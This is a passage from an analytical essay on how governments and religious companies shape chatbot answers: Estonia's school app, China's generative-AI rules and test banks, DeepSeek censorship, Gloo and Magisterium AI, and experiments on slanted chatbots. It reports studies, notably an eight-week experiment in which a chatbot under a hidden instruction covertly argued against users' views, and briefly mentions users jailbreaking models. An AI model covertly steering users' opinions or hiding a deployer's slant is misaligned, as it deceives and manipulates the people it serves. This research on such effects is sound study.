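OpenAI says the Estonian pilot incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. Most of the publicly described changes concern how the app teaches. Apolitical, a network for public servants, gives the example of a student who asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay, whereas the Estonian app, built by OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu, is supposed to help the student learn. A deployer's instruction to make pupils do their own work overrides what the user wants, but it doesn't favour one account of the world over another.

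A national curriculum favours some accounts over others. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while the Russian government maintains that Estonia joined lawfully. Most historians outside Russia support the Estonian account, so giving the two positions equal weight would mislead pupils. A good history tutor would state that it was an occupation, explain why Russia says otherwise and point to the evidence. If the app does this, following the curriculum makes it more useful without hiding the dispute. Testing the app on questions like this would give better evidence of its slant than any description of its teaching style.

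The ministry looked for alternatives to American technology. Riin Saadjärv, its head of education technology, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that it had negotiated with the French developer Mistral, whose product was not ready. She said Estonia would negotiate with any European supplier whose model met its criteria. Under the government's agreements, OpenAI and Google may not train their language models on student data and must store the programme's data in agreed data centres. These terms protect pupils' privacy and give the ministry some bargaining power, but they don't govern what the answers contain.

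Estonia has also opened the programme to outside criticism. The *AI Leap Risk Assessment*, published by TI-Hüpe, the foundation that runs AI Leap, summarises an analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The analysis covers the app's software, technology partners, use of data and effects on school culture. The foundation calls it independent, although researchers at the same university helped to build the app. Even so, parents and journalists can challenge a published assessment, and the UAE project has no public equivalent.

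The app could soon affect many more pupils. OpenAI says its work with Estonian schools and universities reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in its first year, and it lists the UAE in the same first group of education partners. Eurydice, the European Union's education information network, reported in November 2026 that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational schools. Slanted answers are easier to challenge because pupils can still use other chatbots at home and voters can replace the government that runs the ministry, though this doesn't guarantee balanced answers.

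### China's content rules

China regulates chatbots as a class, so a developer can't avoid political requirements by turning down a government contract. The main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

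Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans material that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred. The same article calls for providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, but gives no guidance for cases where an accurate answer would harm the national image.

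Article 17 gives the regulator a way to enforce this by requiring any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. If a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating the content, remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities.

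A technical standard turns these broad duties into tests. The standards committee TC260 published the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks, eight of them under violations of core socialist values. The others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of personal rights. Providers must build three question banks and test their models on random samples from each.

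| Question bank in the 2024 text | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses no more than 5% |

With samples of 300 questions, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted bank has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups, national image, and heroes and martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about politics. The standard encourages approved answers as well as refusals, because the chatbot has to discuss the political system and the first test checks whether what it writes is acceptable.

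The controls also begin well before the model answers. Under the 2024 text, a company must check a source before collecting training data from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. Companies also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. These steps resemble the deployer's source selection and output filter, but the source check applies during training and so affects every product later built on the model.

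Companies can run the assessment themselves or hire someone else. Because companies write many of the questions and face the consequences of a mistake, they probably have good reason to refuse more than the law requires.

### What the rules do to answers

Tests of Chinese models have found what one would expect from these rules. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. Results differed less between Chinese and English prompts than between the two groups of models, which suggests that the language of the question isn't the main cause. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of regulation from every other difference between the companies.

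The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured what models said when they did answer, and reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. As an American agency, it has an interest in that finding, and it chose which narratives to test. But its result fits with the accuracy finding of Pan and Xu, university researchers who used different questions.

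A tester tracing the cause of an answer has to distinguish a hosted service from downloadable weights. In a hosted service, the company runs the model on its own servers and can add a system prompt, a search tool and filters. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. When a company publishes them, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the company's filters.

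Soon after R1 appeared, WIRED compared DeepSeek's app with the same model run elsewhere. When its reporter asked the app how the authorities had treated Chinese journalists who covered sensitive topics, R1 began a long answer that mentioned censorship and detention. The app then deleted the text and offered to talk about maths, coding and logic instead. The model could produce the answer, so in this case the censorship came from software around it. Running the model elsewhere avoided this filter, but WIRED still found some answers that favoured the government's position.

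The security company CrowdStrike found a stronger example of restrictions in the weights in November 2025. It ran R1 itself and asked the model to write code for various fictional customers. When the customer was connected to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused in 45 percent of cases, often after planning the code in full in its reasoning. Because no DeepSeek app or server was involved, the refusals had to come from the model itself, but CrowdStrike could not tell whether DeepSeek had trained it to refuse or whether the refusals were a side effect of other training.

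Published weights also let others change what the model learned. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had post-trained on questions about some 300 topics censored in China. OpenAI was reportedly using the same method for the UAE, but for the opposite purpose. R1 1776's answers reflect Perplexity's choices instead of DeepSeek's, so they need testing too.

### Saudi Arabia, Apple in China and South Korea

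Other national projects described as "sovereign" take many different forms. In August 2025 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain Chat on its own Arabic-first model, ALLaM. The company advertises the chatbot's Arabic and its grasp of Islamic culture and values. This confirms a cultural aim, but it isn't evidence of how the chatbot answers questions about the Saudi government.

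Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple wanted to use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Alibaba would supply software that could filter the output of Apple's own models to satisfy the Chinese government. If Apple built the system that way, Alibaba's filter could change an answer that Apple's model wrote, and the user would have little chance of telling which company was responsible for an omission.

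South Korea's government is paying for public chatbots without running one itself. Its science ministry chose three consortiums, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, for a programme called "AI for All". According to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*, the programme is meant to give every citizen free, unlimited access to services built mainly on domestic models. As of September 2026, a full launch was expected by the end of the year. The government is supplying 512 advanced Nvidia chips and plans to subsidise operating costs from 2027.

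Free access could make these services the default for millions of people, and a company that depends on a subsidy may be reluctant to embarrass the ministry that pays it. But with three providers, users can compare a slanted answer from one with answers from the other two. A government that wanted to promote its own language and industry without prescribing answers might reasonably choose this design.

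### The case for national versions

Governments have good reasons to want local versions. Only a few countries can build the most capable models, and OpenAI reports that the others want systems they can help shape, not just translations. A model trained mostly on English text may write poor Estonian, misunderstand an Emirati phrase, or explain American tenancy law to someone in Tallinn. Sorensen and colleagues also cite studies that found American and liberal perspectives in many models, so countries have reason not to treat the default version as neutral.

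The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that small changes to a cultural narrative can have lasting effects when generated text is used throughout society. This gives a small country reason to worry about importing all its answers from California, and also about letting one ministry choose them.

The arguments from language and law justify only some of the changes a government might request. Better Arabic and an accurate statement of what Emirati law allows both help the user. A chatbot can explain that a law forbids criticism of the ruler without implying that there is nothing to criticise. Training it to present the monarchy's position as the truth helps the monarchy, and the user might have asked because they wanted another view.

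Cultural values are harder to judge, because a government can describe its own interests as the nation's values. A reasonable test is whether citizens can reject the government's version. Someone in the UAE who distrusts the official tool could use the global version of ChatGPT, if OpenAI's plan holds. This is harder in mainland China, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there and the domestic services all follow the same rules. The number of available chatbots is therefore a poor measure of how much choice citizens have.

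Even a foreign model may be less independent than it looks. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that major American and Chinese models were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict speech.

### Whether models are harder to control than social media

Albergotti predicts that governments will find AI models much harder to control than social media. A moderator can delete a particular post, but a model writes a new answer each time and may phrase the forbidden point in a way that filters don't catch. Users can also "jailbreak" a model by finding a prompt that gets round its restrictions. And as open models become small enough to run on phones, dissidents could distribute versions that criticise the government and work without a connection to any company.

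The history of R1 supports part of this. DeepSeek could delete an answer in its own app, but it couldn't stop WIRED from running the model elsewhere or Perplexity from retraining it. Yet CrowdStrike's result shows that someone who downloads a model to escape censorship may still get some of it. Removing it takes skill, computing power and a good idea of what is missing.

A government doesn't need perfect control either. China's 2024 standard would let a model pass after answering 15 of 300 questions that it should have refused, which leaves room for some unpredictable answers and some users who get around the restrictions. Censorship is also harder to notice in a chatbot than on social media. People often notice when a post disappears, and its author can complain, but a chatbot that never mentions an event leaves no deleted post for anyone to miss.

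Albergotti is probably right about people who are determined to find forbidden information, but the prediction looks too optimistic for everyone else. Albergotti also expects plenty of business from people who want AI to make their lives more productive and have no interest in politically sensitive questions. These people have little reason to install a second model. When a political question does come up, they will probably ask the chatbot they already use for work.

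## Religious chatbots with a chosen doctrine

Trump Media never announced which sources its chatbot could search, but companies that make religious chatbots advertise their doctrine. The Catholic news site Aleteia (2026) recommends three Catholic products, including Truthly, which promises "2,000 years of wisdom. Zero spin." A Catholic who downloads it presumably wants Catholic answers and knows that it gives them, so much of the case against hidden tailoring doesn't apply. But Catholics also disagree with one another, and a chatbot can take one side under the label "Catholic," which both sides accept.

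### Gloo's tradition setting

Gloo sells churches, publishers and universities access to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and adds its own instructions and safety checks. In a March 2026 press release, Gloo promised AI that is "better aligned with the specific worldviews of mission-driven organizations". Gloo's guide for programmers, *Grounded Completions*, shows how a customer sets this up.

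Suppose an invented parish, St Brigid's, has uploaded its homilies and confirmation notes and wants a chatbot for its website. Each time a visitor asks something, the parish's software sends Gloo the question along with settings like these:

```json
{
  "model": "gloo-anthropic-claude-opus-5.5",
  "rag_publisher": "StBrigids",
  "tradition": "catholic",
  "sources_limit": 3,
  "include_citations": false
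}
```

The first line picks the model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The second, a form of source selection, limits retrieval to the parish's own uploads. Without the second line, the system would search GlooGrounded, a shared collection that Gloo put together.

The `tradition` setting controls perspective and has four values: `catholic`, `evangelical`, `mainline` (the older Protestant denominations, such as the United Methodists) and `not_faith_specific`, which uses a prompt that Gloo describes as neutral. There is no value for Orthodox Christianity, Islam, Judaism or Hinduism. According to Gloo, the setting affects retrieval as well as writing, so it can influence which of the parish's passages the model reads.

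The last two lines are Gloo's defaults. The system retrieves three passages, though a customer can ask for up to ten, and returns no citations unless the customer turns them on.

The tradition setting is weaker than the press release might suggest. Gloo calls it "a prompt-level setting, not a guarantee of any particular doctrinal position" in its documentation. Bernardelle and colleagues found that the same political label moved some models about five times as far as others, and the effects of a religious label could be just as uneven. A parish that switched to a cheaper model might get answers that are less Catholic, even with the same settings.

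Gloo also warns that grounding does not verify that any given sentence appears in the retrieved sources, and advises customers to check quotations, titles and attributions before displaying them. This is good advice for any chatbot, but a fabrication could do more harm in a religious one, for example if it invents a quotation from a pope.

A visitor to the parish's site would see the answer and whatever else the parish chose to display. According to Gloo's published parameter reference, its response to the parish's software also identifies the model and the tradition and indicates whether the system used retrieved passages. With citations off, the response contains no list of sources, so the parish couldn't display one.

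When a request doesn't set a tradition, the model answers from a general Christian perspective. Gloo reports a tradition only when the request sets one, so the response doesn't identify this perspective. A charity that built a general advice line on this service could give Christian answers without anyone there having decided to.

### Settings for a single church

Equip, a tool that church staff use to draft sermons, devotionals and social media posts, allows a more detailed layer. In *Admin Settings*, a church chooses its faith tradition and denomination and can upload its own statement of doctrine. Software summarises the statement and adds the summary to every request. Equip has no built-in theology for "Baptist" or "Pentecostal". If the church's statement conflicts with its denomination, the statement takes priority.

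Equip illustrates this with two churches. One uploads a three-page statement, and its drafts describe baptism as the immersion of believers and lean towards the view that Christ will return before a thousand-year reign. The other uploads a single page that takes no position on either subject. Its drafts call baptism "an important step of faith" and treat the end times broadly or avoid them.

Equip says it doesn't impose theology but mirrors what each church provides. That is mostly fair, although the model works from a summary of the church's statement, which could omit a careful qualification. Churches that provide no settings get broad Christian language, and those that choose no translation get the King James Bible.

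Only administrators and owners can change these settings. A junior pastor who disagrees with the church about women in ministry, which Equip suggests a statement should cover, would still get drafts that follow the official position. Members of the congregation don't see the settings, but they know whose devotional they are reading and can ask the pastor what the church believes, so they are much more likely to discover the layer than the pupil who asked about Port Ansel.

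### How Magisterium AI gets its sources

Magisterium AI serves a much larger and more varied public. Longbeard, a private company founded by the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched it in July 2023. Its name is Latin for both the Catholic Church's authority to teach and the teaching itself. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) cites company figures of about 510,000 users in 165 countries by April 2025.

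Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* reports that Magisterium AI uses Gemini and GPT models and is "trained on" more than 32,000 Catholic texts. "Trained on" is probably a loose way of saying that the system retrieves passages from those texts. In China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025), Sanders explains that the system bases its answers on source documents so that it invents less.

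Longbeard is also developing its own model, Ephrem, for release in 2027. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) describes it as a personal spiritual companion that will suggest prayers, readings and saints. Depending on how Longbeard trains Ephrem, some of the doctrine may move from a library that users can inspect into model weights that they can't.

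Sanders has argued that the Church should not depend on other companies' systems. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won’t say," he says in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), an interview for the news site Crux. Crux discloses that Longbeard has long sponsored the site. Sanders's argument is sound, but it also applies to Longbeard, which decides what Magisterium AI can say about Catholic teaching and isn't part of the Church's hierarchy.

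Its library has broadened since the launch. In 2023, Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine* described the sources as limited to official Church documents. By April 2024, the library had more than 5,700 official Church documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, according to USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* (2024), a Catholic News Service report published on the American bishops' website. The theology and philosophy works, whose writers don't speak for the Church, made up nearly three in ten texts.

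Ang, a theologian at a pontifical university in Rome, gives the fullest outside account of how texts are added to Longbeard's chatbot. Longbeard gave him confidential material, including feedback from more than 350 users. Users can suggest documents, and Longbeard is digitising the libraries of pontifical universities. Sanders has presented this digitisation as part of an effort to include more varied theology, in response to concerns about Western bias. Ang asks who is competent to decide which texts belong, but he describes no written rule or committee for deciding.

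One user wanted the library to contain only official teaching. Ang disagrees, because the Church has never ruled on many of the things people ask about, such as what "fire" symbolises in Matthew 3:11. In more than 6 percent of the feedback, users also complained that official documents weren't enough. This is a good reason to include theologians' writings, but a service named after official teaching then also retrieves private opinions, and its ranking has to distinguish between the two.

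Ang proposes ranking texts by how recent they are, how much authority they have and whether their wording still suits modern readers. Wording caused a failure soon after the launch, when a user asked why women can't be ordained and the answer cited a text attributed to Thomas Aquinas that describes women as in a "state of subjection". The developers later corrected this, and by May 2025 the answer drew on a letter by Pope John Paul II and the modern Catechism, the Church's official summary of its beliefs.

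Users have less control. Ang asked about blessings and told the system to ignore *Fiducia Supplicans*, the Vatican declaration that allows priests to bless same-sex couples in some circumstances. The system cited it anyway. A year earlier, it had made the opposite mistake, answering "no" when Catholic News Service asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship. These errors favour different sides, so they don't suggest that Longbeard consistently pushes the system in one direction.

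### The answer on women deacons

In November 2025, Zagano, a scholar of religion at Hofstra University, asked Magisterium AI three times what the Catholic Church teaches about women deacons (Zagano, 2025). Deacons are clergy who may preach at Mass, baptise and witness marriages but are not priests. The chatbot replied that "the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons" and that no woman had ever been sacramentally ordained as a deacon. It cited two recent articles from what Zagano calls a conservative academic journal.

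Zagano objected that the chatbot had presented opinion as fact and that the question was still open. She also said it had wrongly applied Pope Francis's statements about women priests to deacons. She thought it gave Catholic teaching accurately on some other subjects, including COVID-19 vaccination and homosexuality.

Zagano has taken a side in this dispute. Boston University's *Should Women Be Ordained Catholic Deacons?* presents her as an expert who answers yes, and Barone (2026) reports on the launch of her latest book on the subject. A source that disagrees with her is therefore a better check on her complaint, and the Vatican published one two weeks after her column.

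Francis set up a commission on women deacons in 2020. In July 2022 it voted seven to one for a thesis that current research rules out moving towards ordaining them. According to America's *Summary of the Study Commission Report on the Female Diaconate* (2026), the thesis describes this assessment as "strong" but says it doesn't yet allow a definitive judgment like the one the Church has made about women priests. Manila Bulletin's *Vatican commission again says no to ordaining women as deacons* (2025) reports that the commission's president, Cardinal Giuseppe Petrocchi, found two schools of theological thought that are currently irreconcilable.

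Magisterium AI's answer was thus close to the commission's view, but it was wrong to use the word "definitively", which implies to a Catholic that the debate is over. Zagano goes too far in the other direction when she writes that the chatbot denied the historical ordination of women "against all evidence", because scholars also dispute whether the women deacons of the early Church were sacramentally ordained.

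A missing document doesn't seem to have caused the mistake. PBS's *Vatican commission again votes against ordaining women as deacons* reports that a synod, a meeting of bishops that advises the pope, called in 2024 for the question of women deacons to remain open. The chatbot discussed the synod's final document but interpreted it as referring only to ministries that don't require ordination. This interpretation may have come from the journal articles or from the underlying model. Longbeard could find out by removing the articles and asking again.

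Zagano suspects that the programmers and bots select preferred documents and ignore the rest. Her test can't establish that, since a library may contain more conservative articles because someone chose them or because those journals were easier to obtain. Another academic had the opposite worry, that the system would favour modern documents because so many older Latin ones were missing.

### Longbeard's defence

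*In Defense of Catholic AI* (Sanders, 2025) is the company's fullest published defence, although Sanders wrote it eight days before Zagano's column. He was responding to Lily Abadal, who had argued in Public Discourse that Catholic chatbots sometimes invent things and that people should go to the Catechism instead.

Sanders replies that for most people online, the alternative to Magisterium AI is a secular chatbot rather than a priest. He adds that human teachers also make mistakes, and that his product is more faithful to Church teaching than the average layperson and many clergy. He also says it directs people away from the screen and towards their parish.

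A January 2025 test by Ang gives some support to the comparison with general chatbots. Ang put three difficult questions to Magisterium AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Truthly. One concerned medieval popes who had let abbots ordain clergy, which normally only a bishop may do. ChatGPT's answer wrongly implied that priestly ordinations by such abbots were invalid. Magisterium AI's answer acknowledged the exceptions, but it cited only the Code of Canon Law and gave no source for its explanation of the history.

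Truthly did worse on another question. Ang quoted Pope Francis's statement that "All religions are paths to reach God" and asked how to reconcile it with earlier teaching. Truthly described the words as "purportedly" the pope's, although he had said them in public a few months earlier. Casting doubt on an inconvenient quotation is a kind of spin, despite what the advertising promises. The test was small, with three questions and one judge, but it suggests that a Catholic product can be more careful than a general one, though a Catholic label doesn't guarantee it.

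Sanders's defence deals mainly with made-up answers, but Magisterium AI didn't make up its answer on deacons. It cited and linked to published articles that supported the answer. In his letter, Sanders doesn't explain how Longbeard selects journals or how the system handles questions on which Catholic scholars disagree.

When Catholic News Service raised the answer about same-sex blessings in 2024, Sanders said that people should talk to a human being if an answer seems imperfect. This advice helps people who already suspect a problem, but someone who has never heard of the debate over women deacons would have no reason to doubt the answer about it.

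### A tradition's teaching and a dispute within it

A chatbot that serves a religious tradition can use a rough test to decide when to attribute a claim. If knowledgeable members on both sides of a dispute would accept a sentence, the chatbot can state it plainly. Otherwise it should say who holds the view. For example, Zagano and the commission's majority could both accept "The Catholic Church does not ordain women as deacons," even though they disagree about whether the Church's position should change. One group of informed Catholics would reject "The Church has definitively ruled out ordaining women as deacons," so the chatbot should attribute that claim.

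The label "Catholic" is useful for distinguishing an answer from a Baptist or secular one, but it doesn't show whether the answer follows Zagano or the articles. Zagano is a Catholic scholar and the articles were by writers on Catholic theology, so the label would be equally accurate either way. Other labels have the same limitation, including ones much narrower than the name of a religion.

| Label | Question | Positions that fit the label |
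|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Is the question of women deacons closed? | Magisterium AI answered that it is; the Vatican's commission stopped short of a definitive judgment |
| Evangelical | Should parents have a baby baptised? | Baptists say no; many Presbyterians say yes |
| Muslim | Is a temporary marriage valid? | the main branch of Shia Islam allows it; the Sunni schools of law forbid it |
| Sunni | May I eat squid? | the Hanafi school generally says no; the other three main schools say yes |
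| Jewish | May I eat rice at Passover? | Sephardi custom generally allows it; Ashkenazi custom traditionally doesn't |
| Hindu | Is the self identical with ultimate reality? | the Advaita school says yes; the Dvaita school says no |

Someone building an Islamic chatbot has to make choices that the word "Islamic" doesn't specify. If the chatbot's library contains only Hanafi manuals, a user from another school who asks about squid will get a well-cited answer that is wrong for them. The chatbot could ask which school the user follows or give each school's ruling in a line.

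Tests of general-purpose models don't show how religious chatbots handle doctrinal choices. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes one of the broadest tests, the AllFaith Benchmark, by researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. They evaluated 27 models on 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction, and surveyed 1,125 American adults about when they would expect religion to appear in an answer. The benchmark can show whether a general chatbot leaves out religion when people would expect it, but testing whether a chatbot made for Muslims favours Sunni over Shia sources would require different questions.

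### Disclosing more than the label

Some products disclose more. Magis AI generates its answers from the writings of one priest, Father Spitzer, according to CatholicMom's *AI for Catholics*. If users know this, they can treat an answer as one man's theology and seek a second opinion.

TrueCatholic AI says its chatbot follows a 2,700-line doctrinal charter that anyone can read and criticise. A scholar or journalist can look up the charter's position on a disputed question, which would be much harder with a private prompt. Few ordinary users will read it all, though, so most would still need a note in the answer itself.

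The same maker scores AI models for Catholic faithfulness. TrueCatholic AI's *Catholic Faithfulness Index* (2026) acknowledges the conflict of interest and publishes its questions and scoring rules so that others can repeat the test. Magisterium AI and Truthly don't appear in the results. A faithfulness score depends on the answer key, much as a coverage score depends on who lists the relevant facts. If the key treated the question of women deacons as closed, Magisterium AI's answer would get full marks.

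Sanders wants the Vatican to help build an authoritative benchmark through the AI commission that Pope Leo XIV approved in May 2026. The commission's president, Cardinal Michael Czerny, doubts that technologies are neutral, calling them "products marked by those who develop them" (Shiner 2026, *Catholic AI*). A Vatican answer key would at least come from the right source, because the Church is the authority on what it teaches. To be accurate, the key would also have to mark some questions as open.

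Ang sets out the levels of Church teaching that Catholic theology already distinguishes, from infallible definitions down to ordinary statements that call for respect but not an act of faith, and practical judgments that may depend on circumstances. A chatbot could label each doctrinal claim with its level and link to the document that establishes it. Two journal articles would not have been enough to support the word "definitively" on women deacons.

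## What slanted answers do to the people who read them

Zagano knew enough about women deacons to challenge Magisterium AI's answer. Most people who ask a chatbot know less about their subject, so a slanted answer might change what they believe. Researchers test this by giving some people a slanted chatbot and others an ordinary one, then comparing the two groups' opinions. They configure the chatbots themselves, and some setups resemble a real truth layer much more closely than others.

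### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most realistic test of a hidden instruction. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without the instruction, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

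The covert argument moved attitudes by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while the single open conversation moved them by about half a point (0.36 standard deviations). In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it grew.

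One reason is that many people never encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it could come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI, and because few Americans have firm views on it. Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested topics to every group's chatbot, but 40 percent of the covert group still never encountered it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

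Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never received the argument, the estimate only doubled, to 0.068. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but the argument didn't affect them more. A passing mention may be too weak, since the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey.

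Some users became suspicious. On five-point scales, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.12 points more biased than the control group did and 0.13 points more likely to be trying to persuade them. They trusted it as much as the control group did and used it about as often, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage a company from manipulating its users. It would deter the ministry in the Port Ansel example less, because pupils there have to use the chatbot in class.

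### When people ask about the subject

Users may ask directly about a subject that a truth layer slants, as when a pupil asks the ministry's chatbot about Port Ansel. Velez and colleagues came closer to this situation in a side experiment they ran before the main one. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a more positive view of social media or a balanced account of its pros and cons.

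The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations in favour of social media, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. The initial effect was about five times that of the covert argument and a little under half that of the open conversation, although differences in subject and questions make this a rough comparison. Both groups had discussed social media, so the difference came from the slant and not from thinking about the topic. Payment may have made people read more attentively, but someone with homework also has a reason to pay attention.

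All the slant in these experiments came from instructions. Velez and colleagues remark that interventions drawing on biased sources could have larger effects than the ones they observed, but they didn't test any. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had already tried something similar on a smaller scale, with a GPT-4 chatbot that answered from a closed collection of articles. Its slanted versions could retrieve only neutral articles and articles from one side, and their prompts favoured that side. This design combined source selection with a perspective setting, as a deployer might.

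In this experiment, 223 Americans researched a controversial question, such as whether sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, should receive federal funding. Some used a chatbot slanted towards their existing opinion, some used one slanted against it, and others used a neutral one. People whose chatbot favoured their opinion moved 0.27 points further towards their own side on a six-point scale, while the neutral group's average didn't move. Their questions were also more one-sided than the neutral group's. The share that favoured their own view was 43 percentage points higher than the share that opposed it, compared with 16 in the neutral group.

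The chatbot that disagreed with its users hardly changed their attitudes, but it may have changed what they wrote. In essays written after the search, the share of sentences supporting the writer's original view exceeded the share opposing it by 16 percentage points, compared with 35 in the neutral group. Both that difference and the agreeable chatbot's effect on attitudes were of borderline significance. If the effect on essays is real, a pupil could hand in the ministry's account of Port Ansel as homework without being convinced by it, and classmates might then learn that account from the essay.

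Sharma and colleagues also took their neutral group from an earlier study and recruited the other participants later, so people weren't randomly assigned to a neutral or a slanted chatbot. This makes comparisons with the neutral group less reliable than the comparison between the two slanted versions.

Readers are likely to depend most on a chatbot for obscure subjects like Port Ansel. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, chose little-known topics for this reason, including the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife law) and covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage). They gave 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning any slant. Most participants used it like a search engine, and about 81 percent of first questions were about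 what the topic was.

On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot raised the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion to about four times those for the neutral chatbot, in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on these topics, apparently because the neutral one also moved people to the left. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved in the direction of either chatbot's slant, while Republicans moved only with the liberal one. Default answers are therefore a problematic baseline, since a chatbot can change opinions without any partisan instruction.

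In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services and asked the chatbot for feedback. Democrats with the conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7 percent of the budget away from education and 5.5 percent towards veterans. Republicans with the liberal chatbot moved 6.6 percent away from public safety and 5.0 percent towards education. Nearly half the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, so this task is better evidence about advice than about factual answers.

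| Experiment | Slant hidden from users | One-sided sources | How the subject came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, covert argument | yes | no | in users' own conversations |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | yes | no | researchers paid people to discuss it |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | no | no | researchers assigned it |
| Sharma and colleagues | yes | yes | researchers assigned it |
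| Fisher and colleagues | yes | no | researchers assigned it |

None of these experiments combined a hidden slant, one-sided sources and users who chose their own questions, as a deployer's truth layer typically would. A slanted answer may have an effect even without a conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment on the AI-written summaries that search engines often place above their results.

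### Why assigned conversations overstate the effect

Most researchers who study AI persuasion pay people to have a political conversation they might never have started. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the largest such study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Stafford's *Language models are persuasive*, the participants were British adults discussing British issues. The researchers attributed persuasive power less to a model's size or to personalisation than to post-training and prompts that make it produce a lot of information quickly. This matters for truth layers because retrieval gives a model a ready supply of selected facts.

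Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how often people will choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot (quoted in Velez and colleagues). *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an estimate that chatbots are about as persuasive per person as video advertisements, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to them limits their reach.

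Few people raise politics on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude, and politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for about 5.75 percent. Those who do raise politics are likely to be the most engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

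This is reassuring about general assistants but much less so about specialised chatbots. Hardly anyone asks a general assistant about basic income, but most people who open Magisterium AI presumably have a question about Catholicism, and pupils use a history chatbot to ask about history. For such products, the results from assigned conversations may be a better guide, especially those from the social media experiment, in which the chatbot slanted its account without openly arguing for a side.

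### Whether readers notice the slant

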